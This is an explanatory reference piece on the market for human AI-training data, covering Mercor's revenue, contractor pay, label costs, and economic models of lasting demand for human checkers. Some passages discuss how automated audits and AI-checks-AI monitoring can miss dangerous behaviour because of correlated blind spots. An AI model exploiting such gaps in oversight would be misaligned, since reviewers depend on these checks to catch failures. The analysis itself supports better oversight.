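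A release decision weighs benefits to the company and its users against risks to other people. OpenAI's rules assign that decision to people who can answer for it, so a model wouldn't get to make it just by being more capable. Those people still depend on models for much of their evidence, because nobody can read millions of sessions in time. If an automated audit misses a dangerous behaviour, even a careful committee may approve the release for reasons that look sound. Reviewers can reduce this risk by reading some of the original transcripts, including ones that no monitor flagged, and by asking how many planted failures the monitors caught.

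## What spending, pay and job data show

AI developers buy much of the human judgement they use from outside firms, which recruit contractors to write rubrics, produce example work and grade answers. Spending in this human data market has grown quickly in 2026, even though models now do much of the routine grading. The growth could mean that people are still indispensable, but spending can also rise for reasons that have little to do with what models can judge. Most of the figures come from companies that sell human data or from groups that campaign for the workers who produce it.

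### From general labelling to professional work

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes two main ways developers pay for human data. They can send existing data to a platform such as Scale AI, which pays crowd workers to label or clean it, or they can commission new material from experts. Commissioned work is usually priced at an hourly rate plus a charge for the firm that recruits the experts and checks their work. Mercor is a firm that mainly sells commissioned work.

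*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 workers and gives a reason for the growth of commissioned work. Ratings from general annotators had made chatbots sound clever without making them reliable. Programming was an exception, because AI developers could test code automatically. For work without automatic tests, such as financial analysis and advertising, they began paying professionals to write detailed rubrics.

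Some contractors now write rubrics, and others grade the rubrics or apply them to chatbot answers. Developers sometimes want rubrics only for problems that models can't yet solve, so contractors must also invent requests that a model fails. In the most elaborate projects, teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants act as the staff of an imaginary company, such as a mining business deciding whether to build data centres. The team produces a hundred or more emails, forecasts and meeting notes, and another team uses them to write tasks that a model fails when working inside the simulated company.

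People still do simpler work. One former tutor played short recordings of conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped talking. An aspiring screenwriter recorded himself asking a chatbot for a fitness plan while banging pots in his kitchen.

Advertised pay reflects the demand for professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 an hour and higher. But advertised rates don't show how many hours anyone works at them.

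### Mercor's revenue and its contractors' pay

Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment firm that used AI interviews to match engineers with technology companies. Its gross revenue was $10 million two years before July 2026, according to Hornstein in *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear*. In the first half of 2026 it was $614 million, according to financial documents seen by the news site The Information. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, so the 2025 total was about $361 million.

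Larger figures for Mercor are usually annualised, meaning that a recent month's revenue is multiplied by twelve. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. The research firm Sacra estimates that it reached $3 billion at the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. Annualised figures show the current pace but overstate what customers of a fast-growing firm have spent so far. Doubling Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 gives only about $1.2 billion a year.

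Mercor's gross revenue includes what it pays its contractors, which is about two-thirds of the total according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Adding contractors' pay to Mercor's revenue to estimate the size of the market would therefore count the same money twice.

In August, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. On average, each contractor therefore received

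$4,000,000 / 30,000 ≈ $133 a day

The total is plausible, since two-thirds of $2 billion a year is about $3.7 million a day, and Mercor was still growing. But $133 isn't a typical day's wage. According to 科技迷M's article, Mercor's count of about 30,000 people covers everyone who works on its platform in a week, and many of them probably don't work every day. The average is about $930 per person per week, which a contractor could earn in 44 hours at $21 an hour or in less than two and a half hours at $400 an hour.

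Briefly's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI* reports that in October 2025 Mercor was paying more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors. That was about $50 a day each, more than two and a half times the earlier average, while the number of contractors had barely changed. Contractors may have worked more hours, or Mercor may have hired people from better-paid professions. Higher rates for the same work are a less likely explanation, since nearly every Mercor worker interviewed for 科技迷M's article described projects on which the demands grew while the time limits and pay fell.

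Mercor's best-known headcount is much less informative. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network has more than five million experts. If they shared $4 million a day equally, each would receive 80 cents a day. Most of them can't be working regularly, so the figure mainly shows how many people Mercor could try to recruit. Scale AI's claim to have more than 700,000 graduates has the same weakness.

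About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most chatbots. These companies spent about $559 million, more than all of Mercor's customers spent in 2025. The growth up to June therefore came mainly from AI developers rather than ordinary businesses buying AI evaluations.

Some of these developers may have moved their spending from Mercor's rivals. Scale AI alone had sales of almost $400 million in one half-year while Alexandr Wang was its chief executive, according to Weinberg's *Scale AI’s Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half*. Measuring growth in the whole market would also require figures for the same period from Scale AI, Surge AI and the other suppliers. Orders can also stop for reasons unrelated to demand. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not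 resumed it by July.

Mercor's revenue may become a poorer guide to AI developers' needs. The company expects foundation-model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to start-ups and large companies. It also plans to open an office in Asia and find customers among Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. These new customers could raise its revenue even if existing ones bought no more than they do now. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, which builds simulated software for AI agents to practise on. Mercor's revenue would include income from this software, which isn't payment for human judgement.

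### What AI developers spend

Developers' accounts rarely give a separate total for spending on human data. Epoch AI, a research organisation, divides AI companies' spending into computing for research, other computing, staff and "other", with no category for contractors who write rubrics.

In an old forecast, OpenAI put its spending on training data at $500 million in one year and expected it to fall, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. But training data can include licensed material as well as commissioned judgements. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years to use its material, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note. A developer that buys fewer articles and more rubrics could cut its total data budget while spending more on human judgement.

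Even without a reliable total, it is clear that human data costs much less than computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At $3 billion a year, Mercor would receive about $750 million a quarter from all its customers, or about 7.5% of Anthropic's bill. Other suppliers would add to the spending on human data, but the gap is so large that developers have little reason to economise on good rubrics. If a bad rubric can waste a training run, an expert's fee is a modest price for reducing that risk, so developers might keep paying experts even where a model judge is nearly as good.

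### Studies of the workers

Three workforce studies cover different groups. The research firm Oxford Economics estimated how many people earn money from data annotation in the United States, as Combs reports in *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says*. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who do small paid tasks on online platforms for *Data Work in Egypt*.

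| | Who produced it | Method | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Economics | Consultancy, paid by Scale AI | Economic estimate | Nearly 200,000 people with earnings, plus 9,000 full-time jobs |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Union and advocacy group | Survey of 160 workers and 15 interviews | Median of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week |
| Raymond and colleagues | DiPLab, a research group on digital labour | Survey, with about 600 to 950 people per question | Average of $1.22 an hour and $58.76 a month |

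An "earning opportunity", the term in the Oxford Economics analysis, could be a full week's work or a single afternoon's, so its figure for people with earnings is not a count of jobs. Scale AI also stood to benefit from a high figure, because US officials were considering a change that would make it easier for firms to use contract workers. Oxford Economics forecast that the American annotation market would reach $19 billion by 2030, but Combs doesn't explain how Oxford Economics calculated either figure.

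The union behind the survey has the opposite interest, and people with complaints may be more likely to respond. With only 160 respondents, the survey is a better guide to problems in the work than to average national pay. Its most useful finding for measuring demand is that 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, while only 30% said they were paid for that time.

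Unpaid waiting lowers workers' effective hourly wage below the official one. At the median, 29 paid hours at $15 an hour come to $435 a week. For someone who also waits eight hours without pay, that is $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. The waiting is also a sign that these firms had more workers available than tasks, so demand for this kind of labour could grow for some time without any new hiring.

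Surveyed workers in Egypt spent an average of 12.3 hours a week on the platforms. Nearly half of those who reported their earnings had made less than $30 in the previous month, and many people's income changed sharply from month to month. The survey is a poor measure of demand for annotation alone because some of the tasks, such as testing apps or liking social media posts, had little to do with supervising AI.

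Pay is an unreliable sign of skill. About 70% of the Egyptian workers had at least a bachelor's degree, yet they earned less than a tenth of the American median. One of them said that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 elsewhere. An expensive label may therefore reflect where the annotator lives and what other work is available, as well as how hard the judgement is.

### Dismissals, job postings and hidden work

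None of these studies tracks the same kind of work over time, so they can't show whether general annotation is shrinking. Reports of dismissals are another source of evidence. In late 2025, according to the website AI Productivity, Mercor abruptly ended a labelling project for Meta that employed about 5,000 people, then offered work on a new project at $16 an hour instead of $21. The case shows that general annotators have little job security, but similar work seems to have continued at lower pay, so it doesn't show that Meta no longer needed them. TikTok's job cuts among content moderators are clearer evidence of replacement, because the company announced them while moving to automated moderation.

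Cancelled projects make it hard to count hires and dismissals. One writer in 科技迷M's article, who goes by Katya, joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. Managers paused it two days after she started and then cancelled it, but within days Mercor offered her another. A tally of contracts would record two hires and one dismissal, although one person was looking for work throughout. Repeated counts of how many different people worked in a given week, and for how many hours, would be much more useful.

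Job postings give some idea of how many people are looking for work. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, found that postings in August 2025 were more than 16% lower than a year earlier, while applications per posting rose by 26%. Total applications grew only about 6%, so the extra competition came mainly from the fall in postings. In 2025, Handshake launched a programme that connects its users with AI training work. When many graduates need work, a data firm can cut pay and still find enough people, even as its customers spend more.

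Official statistics can easily miss these workers. If a lawyer grades chatbot answers for ten hours a week, a survey that records each person's main job will count them only as a lawyer. A survey of employers may miss contractors altogether. Statistical agencies could fix this by asking people whether they did any paid work to train or test AI in the past month, and for how many hours.

Even a firm's time records leave out some of the work. Mercor uses software that records contractors' working time to the second. One contractor, who goes by Chris, turned it off while reading instructions and whenever a task ran over the time limit, because he feared losing his place on the project. If people record three and a half hours for a task that takes five, the task takes 43% more human time than the records show.

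Some work recorded as human also comes from models. When Mercor cut the time limit for one retail specialist's tasks from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she secretly asked chatbots how to make her questions harder. Data firms forbid this because their customers pay for verified human expertise. Nobody knows how common it is, but it means that spending on human data overstates how much purely human judgement developers receive.

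### What a label costs

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of different ways to label German restaurant reviews. Annotators decided which aspects of a restaurant each sentence discussed, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive or negative. Three crowd workers labelled each sentence and together cost £0.41 per sentence. Running a model on one's own computers would cost at most $0.0025 per sentence, and GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would cost about $0.36.

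In Hartmann's pronoun study, where the best model outperformed most people, poor work raised the cost. Hartmann had to discard the answers of 23 of the 41 crowd workers who had declared a background in language, but still had to pay them. The table gives the cost of 100 items in both studies, assuming a pound is worth $1.35.

| Source of the labels | Task | Cost per 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted model | Restaurant reviews | at most $0.25 |
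| GPT-5.2 Pro | Restaurant reviews | about $36 |
| Three crowd workers per item | Restaurant reviews | about $55 |
| Crowd workers, counting all answers | Pronouns | $40.98 |
| Crowd workers, counting usable answers | Pronouns | $93.33 |
| Local students | Pronouns | $68.75 |

Whether crowd workers or students were cheaper depends on which answers are counted. Hartmann calculates that 100 correct answers cost $59.82 from crowd workers and $85.13 from students, because the crowd workers' lower price more than makes up for their extra mistakes. But that calculation includes the answers Hartmann discarded. For 100 usable answers, the students were about $25 cheaper. Hartmann gives no price for the models because AI companies were selling access at a loss and a low price might not last.

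The model prices in the restaurant study are also estimates. Donhauser and colleagues assumed about 10,000 tokens per sentence and multiplied this by the going rates. They produced the labels with a small open model, Gemma 3, and never tested GPT-5.2 Pro, so their results can't show whether the commercial model's labels would have been worth more than a hundred times the price.

The value of the cheap labels depended on the task. Donhauser and colleagues trained other models on labels from each source and compared the results. When the task was only to name the aspect and the opinion, one version of Llama scored 84.9 with Gemma's labels, 85.6 with the crowd workers' and 86.4 with an expert's. The expert's labels helped much more when the model also had to mark the exact words that referred to the aspect, where the scores were 66.2, 65.5 and 71.5. The study has no comparable price for the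 expert's labels, because the expert corrected existing ones.

Professional judgements cost far more than crowd labels. In GDPval, experts needed more than an hour to compare two pieces of work. At an attorney's rate of $400 an hour, a single preference label would cost more than 700 times as much as a restaurant sentence labelled by three crowd workers. A developer that replaced all its crowd workers with models and bought a few thousand such comparisons could spend more on people than before.

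Checking has a similar effect on the budget. Suppose a company has 10,000 restaurant sentences to label. Three crowd workers per sentence would cost about $5,500, while a self-hosted model would cost at most $25. If the company used the model and had people check 540 sentences, enough to estimate an error rate of around 15% to within three percentage points, the check would cost about $300 at the same crowd rate. People would label about 5% of the sentences but account for more than 90% of the spending. The share of spending that goes to people is therefore a poor measure of the share of judgements they make.

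### Why spending might rise

Developers may be spending more because models can't make the judgements, because each human judgement has become more valuable, or because they are training models for new fields. The total alone can't distinguish between these reasons, since it combines several quantities:

spending = fields × pieces of work per field × human hours per piece × pay per hour

Suppose a developer covers 10 fields, has 1,000 pieces of work in each, and needs two human hours per piece at $50 an hour. It spends $1 million. Spending doubles if model judges fail on harder work and people have to spend four hours on each piece. It also doubles if the developer hires better experts at $100 an hour because their rubrics improve the model more. And it doubles if the developer expands to 40 fields while automation halves the human time per piece to one hour.

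| Possible reason | Data that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't judge the work | Blind comparisons of model judges and professionals on new work in the same field each year, with human hours per piece | Judges still fail where people spend the most time |
| Each judgement is worth more | Training runs that differ only in how much expert judgement they use | An extra expert hour improves the model more than it did a year earlier |
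| Developers are entering new fields | Spending by profession and by the year a developer first bought work in it | Spending falls in older fields while the total rises |

Some evidence supports each reason, but the evidence for new fields is the most direct. Data firms have advertised for chefs, private detectives, police captains and experts on the humour of North American teenagers. Public benchmarks also leave much of the economy untested. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* lists 923 occupations, and only 208 of them have a task with at least five questions in the 29 public benchmarks it covers. Those benchmarks include 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 in healthcare. However, Mercor profits from the idea that every profession needs new tests, and its map leaves out developers' private tests.

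Expansion into new fields can't be the whole explanation, because developers still pay for work in fields they entered early. Mercor's map covers five of seven legal occupations, making law one of its best-covered groups, yet recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October. This could mean that models still judge legal work poorly, that good legal judgement has become more valuable to developers, or that attorneys won't work for less.

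The demand for questions that defeat models is also ambiguous. It shows that developers want to train models on work the models can't yet do. But a model that fails to produce a good inventory forecast might still recognise one, especially with a rubric. Only testing the model as a judge could show whether the developer needs a person to grade the answers as well as to write the question and rubric.

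Mercor's average daily pay per contractor rose from about $50 to $133. This would fit the idea that judgements have become more valuable if the firm were paying more for the same work, but its contractors mostly describe lower pay for the same work. A shift towards higher-paid professions could still mean that developers value expert judgement more, but it could also come from expansion into those professions. Telling these explanations apart would require data on pay and hours for each profession.

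Mercor already tracks its contractors' hours and pay, so it could publish much of this without naming its customers. It could report quarterly hours and pay by profession, separate rubric writing from grading, and show how long each customer has been buying work in each profession. Contractors would also need to be free to record all their hours. Otherwise, a shorter time limit would reduce the recorded hours, and the drop would look like progress in automation.

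## Economic models of lasting demand for human judgement

Spending on human data has grown quickly, but a few years of growth can't show whether people will still do this work in twenty years. Some recent economic models address that question. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the work will last because the world keeps changing and people have to keep AI systems up to date. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that AI will do far more work than people can check, which would make good human checkers scarce and valuable. Both predictions are theoretical and depend heavily on assumptions about what AI can't do for itself.

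### A stock of capability that wears out

In the model by Ansari and colleagues, most workers produce ordinary goods and services. The others do human data work, which includes grading AI outputs, writing rubrics, auditing and handling exceptions. Their work adds to a stock of AI capability that makes the first group more productive.

This stock loses value through drift. A rubric that worked for one version of a model may not work for the next. Users may start asking questions that no rubric covers. A company may also change its policy, so that answers it used to want become bad ones.

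The output of the economy is

Y = Ā × k^γ × K^α × L_U^(1−α)

Here k is the stock of AI capability, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, L_U is the number of ordinary workers, and Ā is a constant. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to capital. The exponent γ measures how much capability matters: if k grows by 1%, output grows by about γ%. From one year to the next, the stock changes to

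(1 − δ)k + ηL_S

where δ is the share of the stock that drift destroys each year, L_S is the number of data workers, and η is the amount each of them adds. In the long run, additions equal losses, so k = ηL_S/δ.

Workers can switch between the two kinds of work, so both must pay the same. An ordinary worker earns what one more worker would add to output, (1 − α)Y/L_U. A data worker adds η units of capability, and each unit raises yearly output by γY/k. This benefit shrinks by δ each year, and people value future output less than present output, at a discount rate r. The total value of a unit is therefore γY/(k(r + δ)), and equal pay requires

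ηγY / (k(r + δ)) = (1 − α)Y / L_U

After replacing k with ηL_S/δ, both Y and η cancel, which leaves

L_S / L_U = γδ / ((1 − α)(r + δ))

The share of all workers who do data work, s, is then

s = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

With α = 0.35, r = 0.04, δ = 0.15 and γ = 0.05, this is 0.0075 / (0.0075 + 0.1235), or about 5.7%.

The formula doesn't depend on how good AI models already are or how productive data workers are. If better tools doubled what each data worker adds, the economy would have twice as much capability, but each further unit would be worth half as much relative to wages, so the share of data workers would stay the same. That share is above zero as long as there is some drift, so the paper concludes that automation has no "last mile" after which this work disappears.

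### Where the estimate of about 6% comes from

Ansari and colleagues chose ranges for how fast capability wears out (δ, from 0.08 to 0.25) and how much it adds to output (γ, from 0.02 to 0.08) rather than estimating them, and used conventional ranges for α and r. They then drew 200,000 random combinations and calculated the share for each. The average was 5.85%, and 80% of the results lay between 3.1% and 8.5%. That spread reflects the ranges they chose, so it isn't a margin of error in the usual sense.

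The table changes one value at a time in the example above.

| Change to the example | Share of workers doing data work |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7% |
| Drift (δ) of 8% a year | 4.9% |
| Drift (δ) of 25% a year | 6.2% |
| γ of 0.02 | 2.4% |
| γ of 0.08 | 8.9% |
| γ of 0.005 (below the chosen range) | 0.6% |

Tripling the rate of drift barely changes the result, even though the paper is mainly about drift. Faster drift creates more repair work, but each repair is worth less because it doesn't last as long. The share depends mostly on γ, for which the paper has no direct evidence. Ansari and colleagues call their ranges deliberately low and treat the result as a lower bound, but if γ were a tenth of the value in the example, that bound would be ten times too high.

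In the United States, 5.7% of workers would be more than nine million people. According to Oxford Economics, nearly 200,000 people there earn something from annotation, but the model also counts people who audit AI systems or handle exceptions as part of an ordinary job. Nobody has measured how many hours such work takes today, so it's hard to say how far the economy is from the predicted share.

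The paper suggests ways to test its claims. For example, researchers could measure how often a rubric stops working after a new model comes out, or whether data workers move to new fields when companies first use AI in those fields. The paper also predicts that pay will vary widely, with high rates for judgement that few people can supply and low rates for routine labelling. Current rates fit this prediction, but lawyers also earn more than general annotators in other work.

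The company micro1, which sells expert data and evaluations to AI developers, has a direct interest in Ansari and colleagues' conclusion. Ansari is its founder and chief executive, and Esposito is its chief economist. Their co-authors include Fitoussy, of UC Berkeley, and Zhang, of Harvard. micro1's profile *Ali Ansari* puts the company's annualised revenue at more than $200 million. In a later paper, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), Esposito and Zhang argue that the expert judgement needed for good AI tests is scarce.

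A month before the model appeared, Ansari (2026) predicted in *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market* that at least 5% of human working time would go to human data. Ansari assumed that people spend a quarter of their working time on actual work rather than communication and coordination, and that a fifth of that time would produce structured data, which gives 5%. The model's similar result does little to confirm this prediction, because other plausible ranges for γ would have given a very different figure. The authors' ties are a good reason to look closely at the model's assumptions, though they don't make the algebra wrong.

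### If AI helps maintain the stock

The model's most important assumption is that only people can add to the stock of capability, k. If they stopped, k would shrink towards zero, and so would the output of the whole economy, because output is a multiple of k^γ. As k gets close to zero, each further unit becomes almost infinitely valuable, so somebody will always find it worthwhile to do data work. The assumption therefore guarantees lasting human work in the model.

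Now suppose AI also adds a constant amount to the stock each year. Let m be this amount as a share of what the whole workforce, L, could add if everybody did data work. The stock then settles at η(L_S + mL)/δ. Let R stand for γδ / ((1 − α)(r + δ)), which is about 0.061 in the example. Equal pay now requires s + m = R(1 − s), so

s = (R − m) / (1 + R)

This extension is this reference's own calculation and doesn't appear in *No Last Mile*. The table shows its results for the example, with drift still at 15% a year.

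| AI's contribution (m) | Share of workers doing data work |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% |
| 2% | 3.8% |
| 4% | 2.0% |
| 6.1% or more | 0% |

AI replaces human maintenance almost one for one. Once m reaches R, data work would pay less than ordinary work, so nobody would do it. Drift creates a need for maintenance but doesn't guarantee that people will supply it. People would also stop adding to the stock if part of it never wore out, because a large enough permanent stock would make further human additions unprofitable.

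People would keep some of the work if AI couldn't do the maintenance without them. Suppose the yearly addition to the stock is

(human work)^β × (AI work)^(1−β)

so that it falls to zero if either is missing. The ratio of data workers to ordinary workers is then βR. With β = 0.5, about 2.9% of workers would do data work, however much AI contributed. Whether human work lasts therefore depends on whether AI replaces people in maintenance or only assists them, which the original model doesn't address.

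AI already does some rubric maintenance. RubricArmor finds and repairs gaps in rubrics without any human-written material. A model could also rerun old tests when a new version comes out and flag the rubrics that no longer work. If a company changes its policy, someone with authority has to choose the new one, but that may take a single meeting. A model could then update thousands of rubrics. The harder cases are changes that no one has noticed or written down, such as a new slang term or a shift in what clients expect from a report. A model can help maintain standards in these cases only if it can detect the change.

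### Work that is cheap to automate but expensive to check

Catalini and colleagues start from two costs. In the core of their model, the cost of automating a task is i/C, where i is the task's difficulty and C combines computing power with recorded knowledge. The cost of having a person check the result is

w × t / S

where w is the checker's wage, t is how long it takes for the outcome to show whether the work was good, and S is the checker's experience. A company automates a task if this costs less than a worker's wage, and has a person check the result if that costs less than its budget for checking. This produces four zones of work. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

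| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: short programs that anyone can test | Runaway Risk Zone: business strategies that may take years to fail |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: repairing an old pipe | Pure Tacit Zone: building trust between rival groups |

With enough computing power, every task becomes cheap to automate, and only the cost of checking separates safe automation from risky automation. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of checking won't fall nearly as fast as the cost of automating, because people have limited time and need years to gain experience.

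They measure the resulting harm as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − v) × N

where N is the amount of work AI does, v is the share that people can check, and τ is how well the AI's behaviour matches what people intended, from 0 to 1. If AI does 1,000 tasks, people can check 60% of them, and τ is 0.9, the harm is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 tasks. If AI does ten times as much work and people can check only 30%, it rises to 700 tasks, although the AI itself is no worse.

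Companies may accept such risks because other people bear part of the cost. Suppose a mistake would cost society $1,000 but the company only $100. A $200 check that would certainly prevent the mistake is worth doing for society, but the company saves money by skipping it. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend stronger liability rules, which would make companies willing to spend more on checking. Catalini says in an MIT Sloan article that competition will probably defeat attempts to limit AI to assisting people, so developers should build checks into AI systems from the start.

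Skipping maintenance can also look profitable at first. If every data worker in the example based on *No Last Mile* moved to ordinary work, output would immediately rise by about 4%, but drift would then lower it by about 0.8% a year. The economy would produce more than before for almost five years, then fall further behind each year.

The formula for checking costs counts the whole time until the outcome is known, even if the check itself takes minutes. Catalini and colleagues justify this by pointing out that an expert who approves the work stays responsible for it until then. But in breast screening, a radiologist can read a mammogram long before a missed cancer would cause symptoms. The formula mixes the cost of checking with the cost of insuring against mistakes, so it probably overstates how much work people can't afford to check.

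Companies also don't need to check every piece of work, because the random sample needed to estimate how often a common error occurs barely grows with the number of outputs. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that companies will check samples, and warn that the share of work checked will fall as AI does more work. Samples tend to miss rare failures, so human checking is a more serious bottleneck for rare, severe failures than for common, minor ones.

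The prediction that checking stays human is also partly true by definition. When people automate a check, such as by running tests on a program, it then counts as ordinary automated work in the model. Human checking is only what machines can't yet check, so it can always be the bottleneck in the model, even if it takes less and less human time.

As one of its main remedies, the paper recommends cryptographic records of what an AI system did and who approved it, and it describes cryptocurrency systems as a convenient way to provide them. This remedy overlaps with the career of one author, Catalini, who founded MIT's Cryptoeconomics Lab, helped create the digital currency Diem, and was on the founding team of the payments company Lightspark. Such records could show which model wrote a report and whether anybody tampered with it, but someone would still have to judge whether the report was good.

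### Rival predictions about bottlenecks

Other economists expect very different effects, according to the literature review by Catalini and colleagues. In a model by Restrepo, AI eventually performs every task that growth depends on. Total wages don't fall below their earlier level, but labour's share of the economy shrinks towards zero as computing power grows. Human judgement could therefore remain a source of income without limiting what AI can do. By contrast, *No Last Mile* predicts that data work will always employ the same share of the workforce.

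Acemoglu expects much smaller effects, with AI raising productivity by less than 0.7% over ten years. One reason is that many tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success from which AI could learn. On this view, much of the work that is hard to check is also hard to automate, so it would fall in the Pure Tacit Zone rather than the Runaway Risk Zone. Better AI could move this work into the Runaway Risk Zone, so the disagreement is partly about how fast AI will improve.

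Jones and Tonetti show that a few tasks that resist automation can hold back the whole economy. Catalini and colleagues apply this to human checking, and argue that checking would still limit growth even if AI did 99% of the work. But that limit may leave room for a lot of growth. If a 100-hour project needs one hour of human checking, automating the other 99 hours lets a person complete up to 100 times as many projects, even with checking as the bottleneck.

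### Where future expert checkers would come from

Many professionals learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work early in their careers. If AI takes over that work, there may be fewer experts later, a problem that Catalini and colleagues call the Missing Junior Loop. In their model, the stock of experience, S, grows by

T + P − dS

where T is time spent on routine work, P is time spent practising, for instance in simulations, and d is the rate at which experience is lost through retirement, forgetting and change. In the long run, S settles at (T + P)/d. If T is 0.4, P is 0.1 and d is 0.1 a year, S is 5. If AI reduces T to 0.1, S eventually falls to 2, unless people practise more. The decline is slow, taking about seven years to get halfway, so a company could save on junior staff long before it noticed a shortage of experts.

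It isn't clear that this would make checking more expensive. If the wage is fixed, a fall in S from 5 to 2 makes each check cost two and a half times as much. But elsewhere in the paper, experts' pay rises faster than their experience. If pay is proportional to S^1.5, the same fall makes each check about 37% cheaper. That formula may only describe pay differences between individuals, since the remaining experts could charge more if the whole profession lost experience. The paper doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

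Payroll data offer some support for the first step of the argument. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. By June 2026, their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, while experienced workers in the same jobs had no comparable gap. But the OECD finds that language models have played a limited role in young people's difficulties, and the European Central Bank says existing evidence isn't yet enough to attribute the pattern to AI. A fall in junior jobs also may not lead to a shortage of expert checkers, since a profession may need fewer of them.

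Experts may also lose skills they already have. Catrinescu cites a study of four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found an adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the change and 22.4% of the time in the three months after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so other differences could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, working with AI can make people worse at the independent judgement they need to check it.

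*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who learn by working alongside experts and eventually become as skilled as their mentors. The model suggests that the number of junior jobs is a poor guide to how well expertise spreads. Automation can slow that spread even if every novice still has a job, because the best experts need fewer novices and some novices end up with worse mentors. It can also speed it up. Suppose ten leading experts each run one project with ten novices, so they train 100 people. If automation halves the novices needed per project, they train only 50. But if it also saves enough supervision time for each expert to run three projects, they train 150.

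Ide thinks that early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, though there is little direct evidence on whom young workers now learn from. In AI supervision, a developer could therefore hire many junior graders and still run short of good senior ones if the juniors rarely worked with experts.

In the main version of Catrinescu's model, hiring of junior staff falls until 2027 and then recovers, because AI lets juniors do work that once required a senior colleague. Their share of a firm's staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. But they can become experts only by doing work that AI doesn't cover, and there is less and less of it. This lowers output from 2032 onward, by 1.5% in 2035 and 9% in 2050. These dates depend on an assumed speed of adoption and on a rate of recording expert knowledge that nobody has measured, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. The model suggests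 that firms should give juniors some difficult work that AI can't do and make them responsible for the results.

### Experts who help train their replacements

Expert checkers produce training data as they work. When a lawyer corrects an AI-written contract, the correction can teach a model to avoid the same mistake. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse, because each correction makes the expert a little less necessary. A lawyer who refuses to sell this knowledge gains nothing if a competitor with similar knowledge sells it, so most experts have a reason to sell.

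In the extension of *No Last Mile*, the human share depends on m, how much maintenance AI can do. An expert's rubric adds to the stock of capability, but it may also raise m by teaching models to write the next rubric. Human data work could then shrink because it succeeded. Support Vector Rubrics already shows how this might happen, since it learned from people's choices to pick criteria almost as good as human-written ones.

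Drift in standards has the opposite effect, because a record of old judgements can't show how standards have changed since it was made. Experts would keep their advantage if standards changed faster than models could learn them from recorded work, but would lose it if a few new examples were enough to update a model. Neither paper measures how fast standards change or how fast models learn them.

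The supply of recorded knowledge could also dry up. Developers used to share programming knowledge on the website Stack Overflow, which received over 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014. Catrinescu reports that the monthly total had fallen to 3,862 by December 2025 and about 1,400 by July 2026, as programmers asked AI instead. The decline began before language models, and AI companies now receive many of the questions in private chats. But these chats may not contain an experienced programmer's answer, and other developers can't read or correct them.

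### AI systems that check each other

A company that can't afford enough human checkers may use AI to check AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. In their model, AI checking makes behaviour drift away from human intent much faster, but they assume the size of this effect.

Suppose two AI checkers each miss a share p of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share of faults that both miss is

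p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are unrelated, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second checker still catches almost half of the faults the first one misses. But a company that expects to miss 1% may remove its human checkers or give the AI riskier work, when it actually misses more than five times as many faults.

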